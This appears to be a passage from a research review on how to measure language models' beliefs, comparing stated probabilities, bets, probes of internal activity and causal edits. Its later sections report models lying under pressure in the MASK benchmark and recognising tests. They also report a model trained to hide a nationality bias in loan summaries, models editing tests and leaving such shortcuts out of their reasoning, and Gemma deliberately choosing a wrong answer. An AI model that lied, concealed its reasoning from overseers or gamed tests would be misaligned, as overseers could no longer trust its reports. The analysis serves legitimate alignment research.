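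Neither a second hidden number for each case nor a more flexible relationship between z and the answers improved the predictions. For the best models, the predictions also stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder estimated the relationship from two of the domains and applied it to the third. This result is the closest that a study of behaviour comes to Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition.

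For the best models, a single stated probability also gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. If those answers gave a concordance of 0.9, the stated probability alone would give over 0.86, because performance is measured as concordance above 0.5. So a single report can be a good measurement even though, as Keeling and Street point out, it is a random draw.

The design probably made consistency easier than it would be elsewhere. Each prompt told the model to reason before answering, and most of the decisions came with an explicit threshold, loss or payoff. A capable model can write down its probability estimate and then apply the rule. Consistency in these exercises is weaker evidence about how a model behaves when it has to decide whether to delete a file or trust a stranger's email without being told how bad each error would be.

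Smolin and Wilder also repeated Yamin and colleagues' first test, replacing the stated probability with their own estimate of z. For highly capable models, the remaining leak averaged less than 5% relative to how common the outcome was. This supports the idea that noisy reports cause much of the leak. However, they estimated z from all 16 answers, including the decision being tested, which makes a small leak more likely.

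An interpretationist could take these results as direct evidence that the strongest models have beliefs, but someone who thinks a credence is an inner state that causes the answers needn't agree. A patient's age might raise a model's stated probability through one process and its willingness to recommend screening through another, without the model ever combining the evidence into a single estimate. If age affected both processes similarly, one number would still predict both answers. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their findings and still deny that models believe anything. The disagreement matters to researchers who hope to change a model's decisions by editing its belief, because they need an inner state to edit.

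### Why a predictable model can still bet badly

These results need not conflict with the finding that several models often bet against their own forecasts, because a model's bets can be predictable from its credences without being the bets it should make given those credences. Suppose two models each have credences of 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% that four patients are ill. For each patient, a model can take a bet that wins 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise. It should take the bet when its credence is above 33.3%.

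| Credence | Cautious model reports | Cautious model bets | Understating model reports | Understating model bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | No | 5% | No |
| 20% | 20% | No | 10% | No |
| 40% | 40% | No | 20% | Yes |
| 60% | 60% | Yes | 30% | Yes |

The cautious model reports its credences correctly but breaks the betting rule on the third patient. The understating model bets correctly but reports half its real credence, so its bets on the last two patients look like mistakes. Both models' reports put the patients in the right order, and both models bet only on the patients with the highest credences. Smolin and Wilder's method would therefore give both a perfect concordance, but a researcher who applied the betting rule to their reports would find one error by the cautious model and two by the understating model.

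Weaker models depart from the instructed rule. Smolin and Wilder compared the threshold in each prompt with the credence at which the model switched from no to yes. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of their three example models, switched close to the instructed threshold in all three versions of the choice. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were less reliable, and their thresholds depended on the wording. Models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision about costs. The reason could be caution about gambling, a misunderstanding of the odds or a habit from training.

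A model that calls an event 60% likely but refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds may still have a credence near 0.6. An observer can allow for its reluctance to bet by looking at how it has responded to similar bets, but not from a single refusal.

The same reasoning may explain some of the bets against forecasts. If a model bets on the outcome it considers more likely whatever the price, its threshold is effectively 50%, and its bets still depend on its credence. The models in the betting experiment were also older.

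### Does the belief belong to the model or the conversation?

A popular model takes part in many conversations at once, and they don't all contain the same evidence. If one user has uploaded a patient's blood test and another hasn't, it would be odd to look for a single credence the model holds about that patient.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare several candidates for what holds a language model's beliefs. One is the model itself, but its weights stay fixed during a conversation, and its behaviour varies so much between conversations that no single set of beliefs predicts it well. Another is the hardware, but a company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, on machines that also handle many other users. They take more seriously the idea that the believer is the model as it runs in one conversation.

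Goldstein similarly thinks that each conversation is roughly its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes "quasi-beliefs" to a conversation's thread. Beckmann and Butlin say that, on this view, the same individual can continue even if the company switches to a different model mid-conversation. They also consider personas, the characters that a model adopts. Training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code can give it a broadly malicious character in unrelated conversations, so some attitudes may belong to a character that appears in many conversations.

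The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too thin a connection for a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin answer that a model also reuses the results of its earlier internal calculations, which link each step to previous ones. By the 101st token, Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, draws on 64,000 of these links. This is a good reply to the claim that the connection is thin, but it doesn't show that the links carry beliefs.

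An observer can make progress on the narrower question of where credences vary. Smolin and Wilder asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason about each case five separate times without giving a number. They then made five copies of each conversation and asked for a probability in each copy. With 30 cases, this produced 750 probabilities for each model in each domain.

The reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case, so answers that followed the same piece of reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different ones. For example, the share would be half if the average answer varied between pieces of reasoning with a standard deviation of 10 points, and individual answers varied around that average with the same standard deviation.

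In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder produced 20 pieces of reasoning for each case and asked all 16 questions after each one. Reports generally predicted decisions better, sometimes much better, when both followed the same reasoning. But reports from a different conversation about the same case usually had some predictive value. It seems that training gives a model similar views about kidney disease across conversations, while the reasoning in each conversation affects how likely it thinks the patient is to have it. The experiment covered only two models, neither among the strongest, and a model that reasons more reliably might reach much the same view each time.

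This is a problem for experimenters who ask for a report and a choice in separate conversations, as Yamin and colleagues did, because the model may form a different credence in each. A report of 60% and a bet that implies 40% could then each match the model's credence in that conversation, just as Wolff and Folli's football fan may sincerely give two different estimates on the same evening. With a model, though not with a person, experimenters can avoid this problem by copying the conversation. They can let the model reason once, then ask for its probability in one copy and its decision in another, so that both answers start from the same reasoning and neither can affect the other.

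## Reading beliefs from a model's internal activity

Suppose a model states a 40% probability for an event and then bets as though the event were 60% likely. Even an experimenter who asked both questions in copies of the same conversation can't tell which answer is closer to the model's credence. The model's internal activity might help. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, and anyone with a copy of the model can record them. If those numbers reliably indicated 60%, that would suggest the model bets according to its credence but misreports it.

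Nobody can read people's beliefs from their brain activity, except where scientists know that a brain state goes with a particular attitude. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes "thought logging", a system that would list as many of an AI system's beliefs and desires as possible over time. That is a distant goal, and so far researchers have mostly tried to read one belief at a time.

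### Token probabilities as "revealed beliefs"

The token probabilities, which a model computes last, are its easiest numbers to read. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, compared these probabilities with stated answers in ten open models. Given the same facts, each model answered a multiple-choice question about a probability and also continued a text that broke off just before an outcome, such as the total of two dice. An early version of the study, *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (2024), called the model's response to the unfinished text a "revealed belief".

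The two often disagreed. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was told how common three conditions were among hospital staff. Based on those figures, a staff member called Sam had a 14.6% chance of burnout and a 10.5% chance of anxiety. When asked how likely Sam was to have anxiety, the model gave the correct option a token probability of 99.96%. But when completing a sentence about which condition Sam was most likely to have, it gave "anxiety" a token probability of 99.08%. It then calculated both chances correctly but still concluded that anxiety was more likely.

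This is a mistake, but it doesn't show that the model was 99% confident that Sam has anxiety. The sentence called for the most likely condition, so a perfect model would have assigned "burnout" a probability of nearly 100%, even though Sam probably doesn't have burnout either.

In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) use a biased coin to explain why token probabilities needn't match beliefs about the world. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates human writing may output "heads" more often than that, because people do. A model meant to predict the toss correctly should output "heads" every time, which would make it right 60% of the time, whereas outputting "heads" 60% of the time would make it right only 52% of the time. Only a model asked to state the probability should output "60%". All three models could have the same credence. An assistant's training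 rewards both imitation and good answers, so its token probabilities may reflect both.

A model's action is the word it writes, so the probability of that word isn't an ordinary action either. Completing a sentence about dice also has no stakes, unlike a bet, because no continuation has a higher payoff than another. Wagner and Abend recommend asking models for explicit probabilities instead. This is good advice for anyone who wants a forecast, but it doesn't help an observer who suspects the model acts on a different probability from the one it states.

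### How a probe works

A probe reads the activity in earlier layers. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model playing poker represents its opponent's card as high. She records the model's activity just before it acts in thousands of games, and labels each record with the true answer. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the record by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

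P(high card) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of numbers, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. Training the probe finds the weights that best fit the labels and leaves the model unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on games she kept out of training.

A probe that passes this test may still have computed the answer itself from facts that the model merely stored. Researchers therefore usually keep probes simple. They can also train the same kind of probe directly on the facts in the prompt, to see whether the model's activity adds anything. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) also shuffles the labels, since a probe that still seems to succeed must be finding patterns that aren't there. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) stresses that passing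 such checks shows only that the information is present, not that it affects the model's behaviour.

A probe's failure is also weak evidence. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment that covered 72 combinations of task and model. In 5 of them, three decoding methods all failed to read the answer from the model's activity, yet a pattern in that activity could still steer the output.

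### Better beliefs than the model reports

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared probes with reports in three kinds of game, using Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest, the model and an opponent repeatedly chose A or B. The model could see the payoffs and the opponent's past moves, but not how likely the opponent was to choose each option.

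The probes did better than the models' own reports in four of five tasks: estimating the opponent's strategy, estimating the game's equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player could gain by changing only their own), identifying an opponent's card in a form of poker, and identifying the impostor in a word game called The Chameleon. The models' reports were better at identifying the secret word in The Chameleon, but for that task the researchers didn't train a probe and instead compared the model's activity with its representation of each possible word.

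They then calculated what the models would have earned in 1,000 of the simple games by choosing the best response to the decoded belief about the opponent. In about 95% of games, this choice would have earned more than the model's own.

That figure makes the models' failure look larger than it is. Sobotka and colleagues scored a model by its probability of playing each option, so a model that chose the better option 99% of the time would still earn slightly less than a player who always chose it. The 95% is therefore roughly how often the decoded belief pointed to the better option. The payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10, so in about half of the games one option was better whatever the opponent did. As a result, even a random guess about the opponent would have pointed to the better option in at least 75% of games.

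How much the models lost is stronger evidence. Llama's play closed only 34% of the gap between random and perfect play. Acting on the decoded belief would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

Of the decoded beliefs, the one about the opponent's strategy is the one the probe is most likely to have computed itself rather than read from the model's activity. An opponent's strategy is close to the share of past rounds in which it chose A, and a simple predictor trained on the facts in the prompt did nearly as well as the probe. The same predictor did little better than chance at finding the equilibrium, so the probe probably decoded the equilibrium from something the model had calculated.

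Some of the poor play came from a preference for the label A. The models often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the better option, but gave B much less when B was better. When the researchers swapped the labels, the preference stayed with the letter A. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' play considerably but didn't reliably raise their payoffs, so the models seem to have had trouble choosing well even when given a good belief. A newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, mostly acted on its stated beliefs in games with two options, but did worse with three.

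### The cost of acting against a decoded belief

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used a grid world, a small map on which gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They trained probes to read the model's location, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They define the belief-action gap as the expected value that an action loses compared with the best action under the decoded belief:

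gap = (expected value of the best action) − (expected value of the chosen action)

Suppose the probe narrows the model's location to two cells. Moving left is worth 10 from the first cell and 0 from the second, while moving right is worth 4 from the first and 5 from the second. The table shows the gap if the model moves right.

| Decoded chance of the first cell | Expected value of left | Expected value of right | Gap from moving right |
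|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Okcu and colleagues calculated the gap for 3,194 decisions, once when the model had to move immediately and once after it had reasoned. The average fell from 0.467 to 0.268. But the entropy of the decoded beliefs, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when a belief is certain, rose from 1.494 to 2.085. In situations it hadn't seen in training, the probe identified the exact location 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without giving it a more precise idea of where it was.

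This may be right, but the table suggests another explanation for part of the fall. When the decoded belief changes from 80% to 50%, the gap from the same move shrinks from 3.8 to 0.5, because the two moves look almost equally good. A less certain belief can therefore make an unchanged action look more consistent with it. The researchers also measured the loss compared with an agent that knew exactly where it was, and this fell much less, from 0.681 to 0.582.

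The model probably also did not become less sure of its location, since the prompt showed the whole map, including the model's position. The activity just before the move may have had more to do with the coming action than with the location, which would make the location harder for a probe to read.

The gap also depends on how much the model values each position, which the researchers had to infer from its moves. This is the identification problem again, because if the inferred values are wrong, a sensible move can look like a bad one. The inferred values predicted 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. The researchers also fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so the two averages are not on exactly the same scale.

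Some of their evidence doesn't depend on these values. In three cases, the model chose to walk into a wall, although it correctly said the way was blocked when the researchers asked. Three cases are few, and the researchers asked in a separate run, so the question may have made the model notice a wall it had overlooked when moving. The researchers also tracked six reports about the map while the model was reasoning. Its preferred move changed 682 times, and at least one of the six reports switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. So the preferred move seldom changed because of a change in what the model said about its surroundings.

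The reports were also more accurate than the probes here. In 15 situations, the model always said correctly whether each neighbouring cell was blocked, while the probes were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. Sobotka and colleagues usually found the opposite. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) had already found in *Cognitive Dissonance* that probes can do better on some inputs and direct questions on others, and that combining them can improve accuracy. So an observer shouldn't assume that a probe is right whenever it disagrees with a report.

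### Errors that stated confidence misses

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted wrong answers in the early steps of arithmetic problems and had small models finish the work. A probe distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with a concordance above 0.98, and it still scored above 0.91 on types of error not seen in training. The models' words gave almost no sign of the errors, and four of the five models never expressed doubt in 258 answers each. When the researchers asked for confidence scores, the scores clustered at two extreme values, and answers with one extreme score were wrong about as often as answers with the other.

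The models may not have known about the errors they didn't mention. The probe couldn't predict which planted errors would make the final answer wrong, with a concordance between 0.47 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers had a model redo the corrupted step, the share of problems the probe flagged fell from at least 96% to at most 39%, but the final answers didn't improve correspondingly. The models may have registered that a number looked out of place without concluding that the step was wrong, just as a proofreader can slow down at a misspelled word without noticing the mistake. Goel and colleagues claim only that the information is present, not that it affects what the models write.

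### Information that the model may not use

Suppose a radiologist looks at a scan and misses a tumour. The pattern of light on her retina contains everything needed to find it, and a good enough program could learn to detect tumours from recordings of her retina. Even if the program detected this one, nobody would say that she believed there was a tumour.

Probing can lead to the same mistake because the experimenter supplies the training labels. Suppose a model wrongly believes that its opponent will play A 80% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. Training a probe on the true figure fits it to whatever activity best indicates 50%, so the probe may miss the model's actual belief because that belief is false. Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge this. They define "internal belief" as the most accurate estimate that a simple probe can read just before the model acts, and they don't claim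 that it is a belief in the philosopher's sense.

The comparison with reports is also uneven because the probes learned from thousands of games labeled with the right answers, while the models reported without any feedback. If a model consistently reported half of its real credence, doubling its reports would make them accurate. A fairer test would train such a correction on the same games before comparing the reports with the probe.

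When a probe finds the right answer and the model gives a wrong one, that doesn't even show that the model lost the information on the way to its output. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe of the final layer found the right answer in 74% of the cases that the model got wrong, 37 times the chance rate. The paper takes this as support for the view that the information was "present but not used". But *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample. A model could always choose the first of two answers because that answer always gets the higher score, while the second answer's score varies in a way that reveals which one is correct. A probe of the model's activity would be right on every error, but so would a program that saw only the final scores, because they still contain the information.

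The most direct test of whether a model uses the information is to change it and see what happens. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that a probe could accurately read the ideal belief about a hidden process from the activity of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, but changing that activity did not change the model's predictions as it should have. Sobotka and colleagues pushed their models' activity in the direction that the probes had found. In the simple games, this moved play towards what would suit a different opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in the poker game, it did so in about 50% of trials.

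In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to give false answers about factual statements, and studied a probe for whether a statement was true. They split the model's activity into thousands of features and ranked them in two ways, by how closely each feature matched the probe and by how strongly it affected the model's answer. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared features changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for matching the probe and 1% for random features.

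The shared features affect what the model says, but they may not be beliefs about the statements. In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False". An edit that made the model less likely to say "True" in general would produce the same pattern.

A weak effect also has two possible explanations. The model may have the decoded belief and act on it badly, or it may act on some other estimate that the probe didn't find. Sobotka and colleagues say that the difference matters little under their definition, since either way the model fails to use accurate information it has available. That is reasonable if the goal is to make the model play better, but the difference is crucial for finding out what the model believes. If the model acts on another estimate, that estimate is a better candidate for its belief, and the model's action may fit it perfectly.

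### Causal evidence of a belief

An edit to a model's belief should change some of its choices and not others, depending on the payoffs. Suppose an edit raises a model's credence in an event from 40% to 60%. The model should now pay 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, which it would have refused before. It should still refuse at 80 cents, and it would already have bought at 30 cents. If the edit makes the model buy at every price, the edit has probably changed the model's willingness to bet. The model's stated probability should also rise, unless the model reports its beliefs inaccurately, and its views on unrelated questions should stay the same.

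Swapping the payoffs would be another good test. If an edit makes a model expect its opponent to go left, it should move the model towards whichever option has the higher payoff against left. If the researcher then changes the payoffs so that the other option is better, the same edit should move the model towards that one. An edit that moves the model towards the same option in both cases is affecting a habit, like the preference for the letter A, rather than a belief about the opponent.

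Okcu and colleagues aimed their edits at the model's choice of move, so the results don't settle whether it used its decoded location. Pushing the model's internal activity towards a particular move succeeded 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push of the same size. Editing its written reasoning worked much better. When the model had given its first choice a probability below 95%, adding a sentence that said its second choice was correct made it switch to that move at least 90% of the time. This suggests that the move depended largely on the text, though the model may just have been following a suggestion.

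The best positive evidence comes from a study of abstention, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). Kumaran, Daw and colleagues recorded Gemma 3 27B's activity on 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it was not, all of which it had answered correctly. They then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages from its activity on new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed hardest towards low confidence and on 7% when pushed hardest towards high confidence. They attribute about 67% of the effect to a change in confidence and 26% to a change in how much confidence the model needed before answering.

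The total effect is impressive, but that breakdown is less so. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence by comparing the token probabilities of the answers with the token probability of abstaining, and chose the two sets of questions by the same comparison. The edit could therefore have acted directly on the tendency to abstain and still appeared to work through confidence. Kumaran later avoided some of this problem in Gemma 4 31B by editing a part of its activity that correlated with its stated confidence but not with its token probabilities. Pushing this part towards low confidence also made the model abstain more.

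In another part of the earlier study, Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. They didn't combine this with the edits, but doing so would test whether an edit changes confidence. An edit that raises a model's confidence from 70% to 95% should make it answer when the threshold is 90% but make no difference when the threshold is 50%.

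## Planted beliefs, self-descriptions and pressured reports

Researchers can also train a model to believe something false. Because they know what the model is supposed to believe, they can check whether its answers, reasoning and choices all change to match.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that cakes usually bake at 450°F, when the true figure is 350°F. Another language model wrote 40,000 documents that took the claim for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained the model on all of them. They compared this with two other methods, stating the claim in a persuasive prompt and editing the model's weights directly.

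They then set tasks in which the claim mattered but nobody mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The prompted models and the document-trained models tended to use the false claim, while the edited models mostly didn't. Slocum and colleagues also challenged the models, either by telling them that their training had included something false and asking what they really believed, or by having a second model argue with them for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, but the document-trained models mostly kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge. So using a claim in a task is weak evidence of belief, because a model that is only going along with its prompt does the same.

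Models' statements about a planted belief sometimes did not match their behaviour. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find what was wrong with a text. The two responses can be consistent, because the request is itself evidence that the text contains a mistake, and someone who was 80% sure of the law might still name it as the most likely error. This may be another case of a question interfering with the belief it is supposed to measure.

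None of these tests measures how strongly the model believes the claim. A model that is 60% sure about 450°F and one that is 99% sure would write the same code for the oven. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to vary how bad the consequences of being wrong would be.

The probe results were mixed. An ordinary truth probe classed most of the planted claims as true, including those that came only from a prompt and that the model dropped when challenged. Slocum and colleagues also planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained a probe to tell them apart. It caught most of the false ones, even on topics it hadn't seen, but missed the most plausible claims about recent events. Its success doesn't show that the model disbelieved the false claims, because the generated documents contained more expressions of surprise than normal web text, and the probe may have picked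 up traces of that.

### Beliefs planted through reactions

Developers often give a model a character by training it on examples of how that character talks. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also plants the character's beliefs. They trained ten open models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions came from one of six beliefs about oneself: being incapable or capable, worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable. The reactions hardly ever named the belief.

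The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire with six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief, and recorded each model's most probable reply. On kinds of question that the training hadn't covered, this reply matched the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, up from 17% before training.

The training also changed what some models did. The "incapable" and "capable" versions got about the same number of factual questions right when they had to answer. When they could say "I don't know", the incapable version said it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both versions had answered correctly, so those abstentions were not a sign of ignorance. The incapable version was also more likely to give up after being told that an answer was wrong.

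The models' self-reports and behaviour didn't always agree. The planted belief that they were "unlovable" changed their questionnaire answers but had no clear effect on their behaviour. Their scores on established self-report scales became more positive or more negative but didn't distinguish the three kinds of belief, so for worth and competence, behaviour gave more specific evidence than those scales did.

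It is less clear that the models acquired beliefs about themselves. Their judgements about a stranger called Jordan, who never appeared in the training, changed about as much as their judgements about themselves. In Llama 3.1 8B, much of the questionnaire shift occurred because the model assigned higher probability to certain replies whatever the situation. After Wu and colleagues subtracted this general preference, the shift fell from about 22 percentage points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief over the others. The training may have made the models tend to sound incapable, and therefore more likely to write "I don't know".

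### Do models know what they will do?

A model's description of its own behaviour is a stated belief that researchers can check. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests. One set recorded, for each academic subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. They then asked for predictions of these rates and calculated how well the predictions tracked the real differences between situations.

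| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
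| Other models' actual behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

The models had a rough idea of how AI assistants behave and almost no special knowledge of their own case. One model's answers had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with another model's. Other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour better than its own did (0.35 against 0.24) only when several models' answers were averaged, which cancels out some of their random errors.

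This would be unsurprising if all the models behaved alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of a model's behaviour was particular to it:

share particular to the model = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation that any prediction could reach given the noise in the measurements. If r is 0.8 and c is 0.9, the share is 21%. The actual share was only about 4% for which academic subjects a model found hard, but up to 97% for which situations led it to break a company's policies. There was much to know in the second case, but the models saw only the start of each long interaction, which makes their failure more excusable.

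The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that they gave more favourable estimates. Given only a description of a harmful behaviour, models estimated their own rate at about 15 percentage points below that of a capable AI agent in general. On a test of ability, they estimated their own rate as higher. The models could be insincere, or they could sincerely overrate themselves. Either way, a model's statement that it wouldn't do something is weak evidence that it wouldn't.

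Training a model on its own record doesn't solve the problem. Blandfort and Pawar found that this training improved some predictions but also changed the model's behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it used to behave.

### The reason a model gives and the reason it acts on

Models are also unreliable when they explain a choice they have just made. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software and name the factor that mattered most. Each option had a low, medium or high rating on four factors, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability.

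To find out which factor really drove a choice, they fitted a formula to each model's earlier choices:

log-odds of choosing A = b + Σ (weight of factor × A's advantage on it)

where b allows for a general preference for the option labelled A. Suppose b is 0 and a model's weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1 for safety and 0.5 for adherence. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, while drug B is two levels better on adherence. The contributions are 1.5, 2 and −1, which add up to 2.5, so the model should choose A about 92% of the time. Safety contributes most to this choice, although efficacy has the largest weight.

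The formula correctly predicted 80% of new choices, but the factor the model named matched the one the formula identified only 61% of the time. Some mismatches are minor. In the example, naming efficacy would count as a mismatch even though efficacy mattered nearly as much as safety. Mismatches were much rarer when one factor clearly mattered most, occurring in 11% of the clearest quarter of cases and 42% of the closest quarter.

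Freedman and Toni tested 314 mismatches by removing a factor from the description and asking the model again. Removing the factor that the formula identified changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the factor that the model had named. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since the models often chose differently when given the same problem again or in another order. But this affects both figures, so the gap between them is still good evidence that the formula identified the more important factor.

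When a model breaks a principle it has stated, the result can be harder to interpret. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then had them choose "she" or "he" for a nurse who had just walked into a room. Picking "she" after endorsing the principle looks inconsistent, but the model had to pick one, and its answer may only reflect an accurate belief that most nurses are women.

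### When does a false statement count as a lie?

A speaker lies only by saying something she believes is false, so a test for lying needs a measure of belief. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure a model's belief by what it says when it has no reason to lie. They ask a neutral factual question three times and, if it has a yes-or-no answer, add two related questions. They treat consistent answers as the model's belief. In another conversation, they give the model a role or task that encourages it to say something false, and they record a lie if it contradicts its neutral answer.

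By this measure, GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases and Grok 2 in 63%. People wrote the prompts to make models lie, so these figures aren't estimates of how often the models lie in ordinary use.

The method assumes that the model still holds its neutral belief under pressure. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show that this can be wrong. They told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and found that getting Gemini to say otherwise was very hard. If the instructions had changed what Gemini believed about itself, calling itself Qwen was an honest mistake.

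Most MASK prompts don't seem to have this effect. When Smith and colleagues followed these prompts with a request to stop role-playing, the models nearly always gave their real identity. This supports using neutral answers as evidence of belief, but a model that knows it is playing a part may not be trying to deceive anybody. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own rigid posture and steady voice before assuring him that everything was safe, which reads much more like a story than an attempt to fool someone.

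Ren and colleagues checked their labels by taking GPT-4o out of its role after it had answered under pressure and asking it about the answer. Its account agreed with their label in 83.6% of cases. This is decent evidence that they had identified the model's belief correctly, but not that it meant to deceive, since a novelist would also agree that a character's words were false.

The current leaderboard in Scale Labs' *MASK* scores models on how often they avoid lying, which includes giving evasive answers and showing no consistent belief. The top model scores 96.3%, hardly more than the 96.1% in an older copy, Scale AI's *MASK*, from September 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scores 95.3%, and a late 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 60.1%. Evasive answers and cases with no consistent belief make up roughly 25% to 35% of the total. If the top model is in that range, it openly told the truth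 in only about 61% to 71% of cases. For 27% of the test, there are no neutral questions, because the prompt supplies the facts and the scorers assume that the model accepts them.

A model may also score highly because it has recognised the test. Smith and colleagues found that newer and larger models judged most MASK prompts unlikely to come from real users, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. It isn't clear which way this biases the results, because a model may lie if it takes the prompt for a game or tell the truth if it thinks its honesty is being tested. A model that gave the same false answer with and without pressure would also pass, just as a consistent deceiver would pass the earlier tests that compare reports with decisions.

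### Training a model not to mention something

A model's written account of its work is useful evidence only if the model has no incentive to hide things in it. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality explicitly in the summaries, so it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically.

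Training of this kind makes a model's silence much less reassuring. Suppose a model sometimes takes shortcuts, such as editing a test instead of fixing the code. At first it omits 10% of them from its written reasoning, but after its developer starts penalising any mention, it omits 40%. A reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the model took a shortcut on some task, and knows that it never mentions a shortcut it didn't take. If the reasoning mentions none, the reader should lower that estimate to 9% for the model without the penalty, but only to 29% for the model with it.

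Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed between special markers in its prompt. Before training, the model often went along with such claims but nearly always said they came from the prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of claims, each with its claim between the markers. They then tested it on new claims, counting a success when it acted on the claim without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 claims and to 86% after 10,000.

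In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the prompt. This raised the success rate on some tests, but they acknowledge that it may only have taught the model not to mention where the claim came from. They had therefore kept a separate check that they didn't train against, which measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up in the model's internal activity as it answered. The original model showed clear signs of treating the planted claims as false, but the trained models didn't. This is better evidence than the success rate, though a model could register doubt in a way that doesn't involve those words. The document-trained model gave up its claims under pressure more often than models trained on a single claim, which suggests a shallower belief.

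### Conduct that hides what a model can do

Training can also make a model's conduct misleading. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Smith and colleagues discuss a test that relies on this. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, demands a single letter and says that the right answer will help him build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter, which looks like ignorance, but it then told the user that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan.

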